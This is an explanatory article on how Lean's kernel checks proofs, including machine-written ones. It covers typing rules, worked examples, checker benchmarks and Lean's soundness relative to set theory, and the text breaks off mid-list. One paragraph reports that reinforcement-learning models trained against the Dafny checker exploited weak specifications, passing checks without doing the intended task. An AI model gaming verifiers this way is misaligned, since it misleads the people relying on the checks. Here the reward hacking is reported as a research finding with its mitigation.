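# Lean kernel checking for machine-generated mathematical proofs

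## Lean, its kernel and proofs written by machines

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code that a computer can check. A small part of it, the kernel, checks whether a finished proof is valid, while the other parts used for proofs only help to build them. Since about 2020, researchers have trained language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to write Lean proofs, and have used the checker to determine which attempts succeed. Some of the resulting proofs run to millions of lines. Nobody will read them in full, so confidence in them depends on what the kernel does and how much its acceptance guarantees.

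### Formal proofs and journal proofs

A proof in a mathematics journal is an argument in prose and symbols that one expert writes for others. The author leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, and the proof is published if referees find no gaps. Checking a hard theorem can take a long time. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) ran to 129 pages and, according to Anthropic, took months of painstaking work to check. Mathematicians cannot do this for every result they build on, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes as a trust bottleneck. Sometimes no suitable reader exists. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, took one of his proofs to the people who formalise mathematics because, according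 to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it.

A formal proof is a finite text in a language with an exact grammar. Every step is written out and applies a rule from a fixed list to axioms or earlier theorems, so a program can check the proof without understanding the mathematics.

Formalising proofs is laborious. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at Bonn, told Spektrum that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even when all the concepts are already in the computer. The text grows by less than this suggests. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, estimate that a Lean version is roughly one to three times the length of the informal original. A correct proof may still be of no interest. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers and former journal editor, gave the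 Simons Foundation the example that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### One problem, from question to verdict

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, used it to demonstrate a system that links several language models around Lean. The first model received the claim in English and translated it into a formal statement:

```
theorem theorem_b2f45cfb951a :
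    ∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n) := by sorry
```

The long name is an arbitrary label. The rest means that for any natural numbers m and n, if m and n are both even, then their sum is even. Automatic translation of this kind is called autoformalisation. The word `Even` comes from Mathlib, the community library of formal definitions and proved theorems on which most Lean proofs depend. There, `Even m` means that m = r + r for some number r. Mathlib holds hundreds of thousands of theorems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026).

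The last word of the statement, `sorry`, is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It lets the file compile, and Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, an unproved assumption. At this stage Davis's system used Lean to confirm that the statement was well formed. It then asked another language model, without involving the kernel, whether the formal version still meant the same thing as the English.

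Next comes the proof. People rarely write one out in full; they write a script of tactics, commands that each build part of the proof automatically. While they work, Lean displays the current goal and the hypotheses available for reaching it. In Davis's demonstration a model trained for this task, Goedel-Prover-V2, produced a script that Lean accepted. A shorter script with the same idea would be:

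```
theorem even_sum : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n) := by
  intro m n hm hn
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The `intro` line names the two numbers and the hypotheses that they are even. The two `obtain` lines unpack those hypotheses to get numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as half of m + n and leaves the arithmetic to `omega`, a tactic for simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers. The later steps are the same whether a person or a model wrote the script.

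The kernel never sees this script. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics, fills in details that the writer omitted, and produces a proof term, which is the fully explicit form of the proof. Lean treats every proposition as a type and every proof of it as a term of that type, much as an ordinary programming language treats 7 as a term of type "integer". Tan gives about the smallest possible case: if h is a proof that a = b, then the term `h.symm` has the type b = a, so it is a proof that b = a. For the even numbers the term has roughly this shape:

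```
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b) (…)
```

The proof term is a function that takes two numbers, along with proofs that both are even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. The dots stand for the arithmetic that `omega` supplied, which can be far longer than the single word that generated it. Tactics can save many steps. In Metamath, an older proof language without high-level tactics, Polu and Sutskever needed 48 steps on average to prove the result of adding two numbers of up to nine digits, while other systems generally need one tactic call.

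Finally, the kernel infers the type of the proof term and compares it with the type that the theorem states. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes this comparison as the step that settles whether a claimed proof of P really proves P. If the types match, the kernel accepts the theorem, relative to the axioms it uses. Otherwise Lean reports an error, even if the proof is almost correct.

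The placeholder `sorry` also lets an author, human or machine, check the outline of a long proof before filling in the details. The author states the intermediate claims, puts `sorry` in place of each one's proof, and has Lean confirm that the claims together imply the theorem. Davis shows such an outline for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which a language model had split into five claims. The fifth claim is the theorem itself, word for word. Lean accepts the outline because the claims do imply the theorem, but it does not check whether they are any easier to prove.

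### Why only the checker needs trust

Lean follows the de Bruijn criterion, a design rule named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. In Adam Chlipala's formulation, quoted in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a proof assistant meets the criterion when it produces proof terms in a small kernel language, however complicated the procedures that search for the proofs. A user can then ignore bugs in the search and worry only about the kernel. The manual of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq, describes the same division of labour. According to Lean's manual, each tactic produces a term that the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system.

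The same reasoning applies to a language model. It may invent lemmas or misapply real ones, but this only wastes computing time, because a correct kernel will reject the result. The reasoning also applies to most of the elaborator's work, except for translating the theorem's statement. If the elaborator mistranslates the statement, the kernel will check the wrong theorem. A contributor to the *Zulip Chat Archive*, the record of the Lean community's forum, thinks this is extremely unlikely in practice, because the mistranslated statement would have to pass type checking and still be provable in the way its author expected.

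Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the rest. This is its response to the objection that using one program to check another's work is circular. The official kernel is in C++, and Lean's manual lists independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself. A second checker is feasible only because the kernel is small.

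The arrangement is useful because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a search has 32 candidate moves at every step, a particular ten-step proof is one path among about 10¹⁵. Some moves also require the prover to invent something, as with a + b above. Polu and Sutskever illustrate this with a Metamath proof that 3 + 2 = 5, which uses an intermediate quantity, 4 + 1, equal to both sides. The prover has to come up with 4 + 1, but the checker is given it and only has to confirm two short equations. In their experiments, a single evaluation on about a thousand theorems used around 1,000 hours of GPU time, because the model had to write out 32 candidate steps for each goal it explored. A complete Metamath verifier, by contrast, fits in several hundred lines of code and runs fast.

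### Language models and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Its developers set those numbers by training it to predict the continuations of vast amounts of existing writing. To generate text, a program draws one fragment at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The same request can therefore produce right answers on some runs and wrong ones on others, and the sampling procedure does not distinguish between them. A proof checker makes this less of a problem, because one can sample a hundred proofs of the same theorem, run Lean on all of them, and keep any that pass.

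Reinforcement learning can use Lean's verdicts to train a model. The model makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. With Lean as the scoring rule, the reward can be 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, so no person has to grade the attempts. But training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including unintended behavior. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker compares a program with a formal specification of what it should do. The rate of verified rewards rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but models were exploiting weak specifications by writing programs that met them without doing the intended task. Tan then filtered out the vulnerable tasks and changed the training so that models could respond to the checker's feedback. On the remaining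 tasks, the gain was smaller, from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### From Lean 0.1 to the AI laboratories

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 and released version 0.1 on 16 June 2014. According to Lean's manual, the goal was to combine a small kernel that others could reimplement with the convenience of the automatic solvers already common in software verification. For several years the only other person contributing code was Sebastian Ullrich, who had arrived as a visiting master's student at Carnegie Mellon. Mathlib dates from July 2017, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the organisation that now develops the language.

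GPT-f, the first well-known prover built on a modern language model, used Metamath rather than Lean. Polu and Sutskever, then at OpenAI, chose Metamath in 2020 because its verifier is fast and because a goal, together with the list of earlier theorems, describes the whole state of a proof. They trained a model on the roughly 38,000 proofs in the main Metamath library to produce a proof step when given a goal. To prove a theorem, the system sampled 32 candidate steps, discarded those the verifier rejected, added the subgoals from the rest to a queue, and continued with whichever goal the model had reached with the highest confidence.

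Polu and Sutskever then retrained the model on its own successes, a method close to expert iteration. After two rounds of retraining on verified proofs alone, their 700-million-parameter model proved 43.15% of the validation theorems, up only slightly from 42.56%. It reached 47.21% when it also learned to predict which goals would turn out to be provable and those predictions guided the search. With a longer search and more attempts per theorem, the final system proved 56.22% of the held-out test theorems, against 21.16% for the best earlier program. People had already proved all of these theorems, so the score is little evidence that the system can discover new mathematics. However, GPT-f found 23 proofs shorter than the ones in the library, and the Metamath community adopted them. Polu and Sutskever compared the setting to Go, where a program can also score its own play automatically and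 generate new training data without limit.

De Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (the FRO), a non-profit, in July 2023. That same month, volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4, the current version of the language. A year later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had been trained using Lean to check its proofs, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

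By 2026 the large AI laboratories were using Lean for research mathematics. In August OpenAI published ten results on long-open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to the AI system, while OpenAI's staff helped write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contain no `sorry` and took this as a sign that every step is verified. However, a file without `sorry` can still rely on an unproved axiom, which is just as much of a gap and requires a separate check.

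In September, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written over eleven days, building on Mathlib and two existing projects about the theorem. People sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the run, puts this at more than five times the size of Mathlib. That same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI and a competing pair of mathematicians had both used Lean for their results. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports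 that when Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November, he released a Lean library of 17 million lines with a four-page note.

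## What the kernel does when it checks a proof

The kernel checks a proof by inferring the proof term's type and comparing it with the theorem's statement, following a fixed list of rules. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025), which describes a second Lean checker written in Lean, sets out these rules, and the core ones fit on one page.

### Propositions as types

Lean treats propositions as types, so logical connectives are ways of building types. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q, so Lean writes the implication as the function type p → q. If h1 is such a function and h2 is a proof of p, then the application `h1 h2` is a proof of q. This inference is modus ponens, and *Notes on Lean* proves it with that term.

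A proof that every x in A has some property B is also a function. It takes a particular x and returns a proof that x has the property. The type of the result therefore depends on x, and Lean writes the function's type as `∀ x : A, B`, or as `A → B` when B does not mention x.

Carneiro's formal version of the language has six kinds of expression: variables, constants (the names of earlier definitions and theorems), functions, applications of a function to an argument, ∀-types, and universes (the types of types). The kernel's data format adds a few more, such as a compact form for whole numbers.

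### The typing rules

The basic judgement has the form Γ ⊢ t : T, which means that the term t has type T in the context Γ. The context is the list of variables currently available, each with its type. When T is a proposition, the judgement means that t proves T from the hypotheses in Γ. Slightly simplified, the main rules are:

```
variable      if Γ contains x : A,
              then Γ ⊢ x : A

function      if Γ, x : A ⊢ t : B,
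              then Γ ⊢ (fun x : A => t) : (∀ x : A, B)

application   if Γ ⊢ f : (∀ x : A, B) and Γ ⊢ a : A,
              then Γ ⊢ f a : B[x := a]

conversion    if Γ ⊢ t : A and Γ ⊢ A ≡ B,
              then Γ ⊢ t : B
```

The variable rule lets a proof use any hypothesis in the context. The function rule matches how a mathematician proves that A implies B, by assuming A, deriving B, and then dropping the assumption. In the application rule, the argument must have the type the function expects. The notation B[x := a] means B with a in place of x. The conversion rule lets the kernel replace a type with an equal one, where "equal" has a technical meaning that involves computation.

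The kernel finds a constant's type by looking up what it recorded when it admitted that definition or theorem. When a proof cites earlier theorems, the kernel therefore uses only their statements and does not check their proofs again.

Even the substitution in the application rule needs care. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching checker for arithmetic, warns about formulas like ∀ y, x = y. This formula means that everything equals x. If a program replaces x with an outer variable also named y, the formula becomes ∀ y, y = y, which is trivially true. Checkers avoid this by discarding names and identifying each variable by counting outwards to the place that introduces it. They must then adjust these numbers whenever they move an expression.

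### One proof, line by line

Take the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p". Its proof uses three constants about "and", which Lean calls `And` and displays as ∧:

```
And.left  : ∀ a b : Prop, a ∧ b → a
And.right : ∀ a b : Prop, a ∧ b → b
And.intro : ∀ a b : Prop, a → b → a ∧ b
```

`Prop` is the type of propositions. Here is the proof term in full; the @ signs mean that no argument is left implicit.

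```
theorem and_swap : ∀ p q : Prop, p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun (p q : Prop) =>          -- 1
  fun (h : p ∧ q) =>           -- 2
    @And.intro q p             -- 3
      (@And.right p q h)       -- 4
      (@And.left p q h)        -- 5
```

1. The kernel confirms that `Prop` is a type, then adds p and q to the context with that type.
2. It confirms that p ∧ q is a type and adds the hypothesis h : p ∧ q.
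3. `And.intro` starts with the type ∀ a b : Prop, a → b → a ∧ b. Applying it to q and p gives q → p → q ∧ p, so the next two arguments must be a proof of q and a proof of p.
4. Applied to p and q, `And.right` has the type p ∧ q → q. By the variable rule h has type p ∧ q, which is what the function expects, so the result has type q.
5. In the same way, `And.left` applied to h has type p.

Both arguments have the required types, so the expression on lines 3 to 5 has type q ∧ p. The kernel then applies the function rule to the functions it entered on lines 1 and 2, which gives the whole term the type ∀ p q : Prop, p ∧ q → q ∧ p. This type matches the theorem's statement symbol for symbol, so the kernel accepts the proof.

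### Equality by computation

Types often match only after some calculation. In the earlier proof about even numbers, the hypothesis `hm` has type `Even m`, but the proof uses it as a statement of the form "there exists an r". The kernel has to unfold `Even m` to `∃ r, m = r + r` before the types match. Two expressions are definitionally equal when Lean's rules make them interchangeable in this way, without a separate proof that they are equal.

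A program can output a type. In an example from Lean's manual, a function takes a number n and returns the type of lists with exactly n entries. To find the type for n = 0, the kernel must run the function.

The simplest proof by computation is:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := Eq.refl 4
```

The constant `Eq.refl` proves a = a for any a, so `Eq.refl 4` has type 4 = 4. The theorem states 2 + 2 = 4. The conversion rule applies if the two types are definitionally equal, so the kernel compares them piece by piece. The right-hand sides are both 4, and on the left it has to compare 4 with 2 + 2.

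Addition on the natural numbers satisfies two equations by definition, a + 0 ≡ a and a + succ n ≡ succ (a + n), where `succ` gives the next number. They yield:

```
2 + 2  ≡  2 + succ 1
       ≡  succ (2 + 1)
       ≡  succ (succ (2 + 0))
       ≡  succ (succ 2)
       ≡  4
```

Working this way with large numbers would be impractical, since a million would be a million nested copies of `succ`. The kernel therefore stores numbers in compact form and has fast built-in versions of 15 functions, including addition, multiplication and division. For 2 + 2, it reduces both arguments to numbers and adds them directly. To justify this shortcut, Carneiro's checker first confirms that the file's definition of addition satisfies the two equations above.

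If the statement is changed to 2 + 2 = 5 and the term stays the same, the left-hand sides still agree, because 2 + 2 computes to 4. On the right, the kernel compares 4 with 5. These are different number literals with nothing left to unfold, so the comparison fails and the kernel rejects the proof. Using `Eq.refl 5` instead moves the failure to the left-hand side, where the kernel compares 5 with 4. Such checks are fast. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* gives results for a checker written in Rust, which accepted a valid test on adding number literals in 1.76 milliseconds and rejected an invalid one in 1.80.

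Computation can also prove some equations that contain variables. An example in Lean's documentation proves that adding 2 twice to any number a gives a + 4, again by reducing both sides until they are identical. This method can't prove 2 + a = a + 2, because addition is defined by recursion on its second argument, which in 2 + a is the unknown a. Proving that equation requires induction.

Definitional equality has two further kinds of rule. The eta rules equate a function f with `fun x => f x`, and a structure with the one rebuilt from its own fields. Proof irrelevance makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal:

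```
if Γ ⊢ p : Prop and Γ ⊢ h : p and Γ ⊢ h' : p,
then Γ ⊢ h ≡ h'
```

*Definitional equality* gives a short procedure for this check, using any two proofs of 2 + 2 = 4 as its example. A checker infers the types of the two terms, confirms that both types are propositions, and tests whether those propositions are equal. It never has to compare the proofs themselves, however long they are. This matters when data carries a proof. If two programs return the number 6 with different proofs that it is even, the two results are equal.

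Finding the right sequence of unfoldings is the hard part. Carneiro calls the worst-case amount of computation "galactically large", so the kernel relies on shortcuts. It first looks for expressions that are identical or that it has already found equal. If both sides apply the same definition, it compares the arguments before unfolding anything. It also evaluates lazily, stopping once the outermost part of an expression is visible, because that is often enough to settle the comparison.

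### Inductive types and universe levels

Lean defines the natural numbers in a file rather than building them into the logic. They are an inductive type, which is a type defined by listing the constructors that produce its elements. Their constructors are `zero` and `succ`. "And" is also an inductive type, with `And.intro` as its only constructor.

When the kernel admits an inductive type, it adds a constant called the recursor, along with equations for computing with it. In lecture slides, Carneiro (2025) gives the recursor for the natural numbers. In Lean-like notation it is:

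```
rec : ∀ C : ℕ → Sort u,
        C zero → (∀ n, C n → C (succ n)) → ∀ n, C n

rec C z s zero      ≡  z
rec C z s (succ n)  ≡  s n (rec C z s n)
```

If C n is a proposition, this is proof by induction, in which a proof for zero and a step from n to n + 1 give a proof for every n. If C n is a type of data, the same constant defines functions by recursion. For example, if z is a and s applies `succ` to the previous result, the function is addition, with the two equations used for 2 + 2. Unlike Rocq's kernel, Lean's does not need a separate test that recursive definitions terminate, because every recursive function in Lean is ultimately defined by a recursor.

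Some inductive definitions would make it possible to prove a contradiction, and from it any statement, so the kernel checks each definition before admitting it. The type being defined must not appear to the left of an arrow in the type of an argument to its own constructor. Carneiro's slides illustrate the reason with a type T whose constructor takes a function from T to a two-element type and returns an element of T. Such a function labels every element of T yes or no. The constructor would turn each labelling into a different element of T, but Cantor's theorem implies that a set always has more labellings than elements.

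Universe levels also prevent contradictions. Every expression has a type, including types themselves. The type of ℕ is `Type`, the type of `Type` is `Type 1`, and so on. The lowest level is `Prop`, which the kernel numbers `Sort 0`. `Type` is `Sort 1`, and each `Sort u` has type `Sort (u + 1)`. Some systems without such levels are inconsistent because of Girard's paradox, which is related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

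The kernel calculates the level of every type it checks. If A is in `Sort u` and B is in `Sort v`, then ∀ x : A, B is in `Sort (imax u v)`, where imax u v is 0 when v is 0 and the larger of u and v otherwise. The exception for 0 means that a statement about every member of a type is still a proposition, however high the type's level. The theorem about swapping "and" depends on this exception because its statement ranges over all propositions. `Prop` is in `Sort 1`, but the body of the statement is in `Sort 0`, and imax 1 0 is 0, so the whole statement is in `Sort 0`. There is no such exception for data, so a structure that stores an arbitrary member of `Type` must be in `Type 1` or higher, and the kernel rejects a declaration that puts it lower.

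### Why a rejection refutes nothing

Swapping lines 4 and 5 in the proof of `and_swap` puts a proof of p where `And.intro` requires a proof of q. The kernel compares p with q, two different variables that it cannot unfold, and rejects the proof term, even though the theorem is still true.

The kernel can also reject a correct proof. In Carneiro's account, the equality test fails if none of its steps has worked, which does not show that the two expressions differ. His specification for the test likewise guarantees that the expressions are equal when it returns true, but guarantees nothing when it returns false. Lean cannot fully fix this because its definitional equality is undecidable, which means no program can always finish and always give the right answer. MetaRocq, a verified checker for Rocq's language, has been proved complete, so the limitation comes from the particular rules of Lean's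 logic.

The kernel's equality test is not transitive, as Lean's manual notes. The kernel may accept a ≡ b and b ≡ c but fail on a ≡ c, because it does not try b as an intermediate step. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, includes a case in which the official kernel accepts the first two equalities but rejects the third. A proof's author can usually work around this by stating a = b and b = c as separate equations and joining them with the theorem that equality is transitive.

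Time also limits what a checker can verify. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found an expression that Lean's rules allow but whose evaluation never ends, so checkers need a cutoff. Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, which is enough for everything in Mathlib. In the Arena, the official kernel runs out of time on a 32-kilobyte test that several other checkers accept. The Arena treats this test as a corner case with no required answer, and such cases rarely matter in practice.

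A checker can still reject a large, valid proof. In late November 2026, Carneiro's checker correctly rejected all 97 of the Arena's invalid tests but accepted only 143 of the 150 valid ones. One of the valid tests it rejected, navier-stokes-euler, is a 1.5-gigabyte file that the official kernel accepts in 11.2 minutes. Rejecting a valid proof wastes the author's time, but it does not let a false theorem through.

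Refuting a statement in Lean requires a proof of its negation. Lean defines "not P" as P → False, where `False` is a proposition with no constructors and hence no direct proof. A refutation of 2 + 2 = 5 is a function that turns a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 into a proof of `False`. One way to write this function is to use a property C of numbers for which C 4 computes to `True` and C 5 computes to `False`. C (2 + 2) has a trivial proof, and the assumed equation lets the function replace 2 + 2 with 5 to get a proof of C 5, which is a proof of `False`. The original claim is refuted only once the kernel accepts this function, which it checks by the same rules as any other term.

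### What checking costs

A checker can be very small if the logic is simple. Peano Lab's checker handles arithmetic in 234 lines, with one case for each rule of inference. A full Lean checker must also handle inductive types and universe levels, support fast computation, and be able to check Mathlib.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* measures the computing resources that checking takes on a file containing all of Mathlib's definitions, theorems and proofs. The file is 5.9 gigabytes and has 112.1 million lines. Each of the programs below accepted it. All except the official kernel are external checkers, which re-check proofs exported from Lean.

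| Checker | Language | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| Lean4Lean (Carneiro) | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 min | 4.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| nano-lean | Rust | 63.0 s | 5.0 GB |

The Arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, assuming a fixed rate of 6 billion per second. This makes the checkers comparable within one round of testing, but it ignores any time they save by running on several cores. In an earlier single-threaded measurement on an Intel i7, Carneiro recorded 44.54 minutes for the official kernel and 58.79 minutes for his own.

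The official kernel spends an average of about ten milliseconds or less on each Mathlib theorem. Chris Bailey, who wrote Nanoda, explained in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that Nanoda is fast because it serves only one purpose, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management than the official kernel.

A proof's length is a poor predictor of how long it takes to check. One valid test in the Arena is only 111 kilobytes, but the official kernel takes 14 seconds to check it, while nano-lean is more than 11,000 times faster. This is probably because the two programs unfold definitions in different orders, and a bad order can make a checker do an enormous, unnecessary calculation.

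## What acceptance implies if the logic is sound

If the kernel accepts a theorem and has no bugs, the theorem follows from Lean's rules. The theorem is guaranteed to be true only if those rules are sound, meaning that every statement provable from them is true in the intended interpretation, where ℕ means the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that `False` can't be proved, so consistent rules can still allow proofs of false statements.

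Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, imagine a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of a statement equivalent to this one:

```
∀ a : ℕ, ∃ b : ℕ, ∀ c d : ℕ,
  (c + 2) * (d + 2) ≠ a + b ∧ (c + 2) * (d + 2) ≠ a + b + 2
```

The product of c + 2 and d + 2 can be any composite number, so the formula means that for every a, some number at least as large as a is not composite, and neither is the number two above it. This is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The mathematician is already convinced that Lean is free of contradiction, but that alone is not a good enough reason to believe the conjecture.

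### Why consistency does not give truth

ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, and nearly all ordinary mathematics can be derived from it. A proof from these axioms is a finite text, which can be encoded as a number. The claim that ZFC is consistent, written Con(ZFC), is therefore a claim about arithmetic, namely that no number encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1.

Suppose Con(ZFC) is true. Then ZFC cannot prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding ¬Con(ZFC) as an axiom therefore causes no contradiction, because otherwise ZFC would prove Con(ZFC). But the enlarged theory proves that some number encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, although no such number exists. It also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not encode such a proof. The theory stays consistent because no finite proof can cover every number. Bresolin and Mamino use this example to show that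 a proof in a consistent theory can be poor evidence for the statement it proves.

For some statements, consistency is enough to ensure that what a theory proves is true. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, a finite calculation would confirm a counterexample, so any theory with basic arithmetic could refute the conjecture. A consistent theory cannot prove something it also refutes, so if it proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. This argument doesn't work for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no finite calculation can confirm that a given pair is the last.

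### The three standard axioms

Most Lean proofs use more than the typing rules. Lean's core library declares three axioms, which are constants that have a type but no proof:

```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

The axiom `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. For example, p ∧ q and q ∧ p become equal, so a proof can replace one with the other anywhere.

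`Quot.sound` is an axiom about quotients, which are types that treat certain elements as the same. For arithmetic on a clock face, let `r a b` mean that a and b differ by a multiple of 12. `Quot.mk r` sends each number to its place on the clock, and by the axiom, 1 and 13 have the same place. The kernel also has a built-in rule for computing with functions on quotients. Lean's library uses quotients to prove that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

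`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without specifying which one. Together with the other two axioms, it implies the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, which mathematicians use freely in proofs by contradiction. But the kernel has no rule for evaluating `Classical.choice`, so an expression of type ℕ that uses it may never reduce to a numeral, although it still denotes a number.

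Carneiro notes that the kernel's rules without these three axioms form a smaller system, and that logicians have studied it less. His soundness argument covers the larger system with all three, but not any other axiom that a file declares, such as the one that records a `sorry`. It also doesn't cover `native_decide`, a tactic that Mathlib bans and that has the kernel trust the result of running compiled code.

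### Comparing Lean with set theory

Werner and Carneiro each proved one half of a comparison between Lean's type theory and set theory. Both halves involve inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on smaller sets, such as taking all subsets, never produce a set that large. The sets built below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. If ZFC proved that such a cardinal exists, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

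In 1997 Benjamin Werner built set theory inside a type theory close to Lean's. He represented a set as a tree whose branches lead to its elements, which are also trees. Two trees count as the same set if every branch of each matches some branch of the other. With universe levels up to n + 2, type theory with a form of choice can prove all the axioms of ZFC plus the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, so if Lean is consistent, that set theory is too.

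Mario Carneiro proved in his 2019 master's thesis that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC with inaccessible cardinals is consistent. His proof interprets every Lean type as a set and every term as an element of its type's set. A proposition becomes either the empty set or a set with one element, which stands for all of its proofs. `False` becomes the empty set, so no term can have type `False`. The axiom `propext` holds because equivalent propositions become the same set, and `Classical.choice` holds because ZFC has its own axiom of choice. Each universe above `Prop` has to be closed under forming function types, and the sets below an inaccessible cardinal have this property. Any one proof uses finitely many universe levels, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals.

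These results show that the two systems are equiconsistent: if either is consistent, so is the other. This is still too weak for the twin prime example, because ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are also equiconsistent but prove different theorems. In 2026 Bresolin and Mamino proved a stronger result. Let φ be any sentence of second-order arithmetic, which can speak about all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers. Then

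```
ZFC∞ proves φ   if and only if   Lean proves φ
```

where ZFC∞ is ZFC with inaccessible cardinals added. Bresolin and Mamino describe the extra assumption as "infinitely many" inaccessibles, but their proof uses only a finite number at a time. The theorem needs this weaker reading. A single axiom asserting infinitely many at once would let set theory prove that Lean is consistent, which Lean itself cannot do.

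To get from set theory to Lean, Bresolin and Mamino start with Werner's tree model, which contains sets that act as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They prove that these sets match Lean's ℕ exactly and that sets of them match Lean's sets of naturals, so a statement true of one version is true of the other. They have formalised this step in Lean. For the other direction, they calculate what ℕ, addition and multiplication become in Carneiro's interpretation and find that all three behave as usual. A Lean proof of φ therefore yields a proof of φ in set theory.

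The choice of ℕ matters because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), in which one of the "numbers" supposedly encodes a contradiction in ZFC. If φ were about that model's numbers, a Lean proof could establish something false of the actual natural numbers. Bresolin and Mamino therefore use the translation that Lean's users take for granted, in which a number is an element of ℕ.

A mathematician who accepts ZFC∞ should therefore accept the twin prime conjecture if there is a Lean proof of it. The theorem covers a large part of mathematics, because sets of naturals can encode real numbers and continuous functions, but it doesn't cover statements about all functions from the reals to the reals. For those, Carneiro's interpretation still turns a Lean proof into a true statement about sets, but someone has to check separately that the statement has its usual meaning.

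### Why no proof can be absolute

These guarantees mean little to someone who doubts ZFC∞. Every such guarantee has a similar gap, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Reservoir's *Foundation*, the page for a library of mathematical logic, lists this theorem among the results formalised in Lean 4.

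If Lean is consistent, no Lean proof using only the standard axioms can establish its consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but the same doubt applies to that theory. A Lean proof of Lean's consistency would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

The remaining evidence is that mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and that the existence of inaccessible cardinals is among the weakest extra assumptions set theorists study. This evidence is relevant to Lean because, by Bresolin and Mamino's theorem, any arithmetical falsehood provable in Lean would also be provable in ZFC∞.

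### What Lean4Lean has proved

Even if the logic is sound, a program that checks proofs may not follow its rules correctly. A verified checker comes with a mathematical proof that it does. Providing such a proof is the long-term aim of Lean4Lean, a checker Carneiro wrote in Lean. It copies the structure of the official C++ kernel closely enough that the two share most of their peculiarities.

Carneiro's 2019 thesis proves soundness for an earlier version of Lean. The Lean 4 kernel has since gained features such as eta for structures and nested inductive types. In a nested type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree stores a list of trees. According to Carneiro, his proof no longer applies directly, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

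Carneiro has verified the main body of the program, which consists of four functions that call one another. One infers types, one tests definitional equality, and two unfold expressions. He has proved that the equality test meets its specification and that a term really has the type that the inference function returns for it. Several parts are unfinished:

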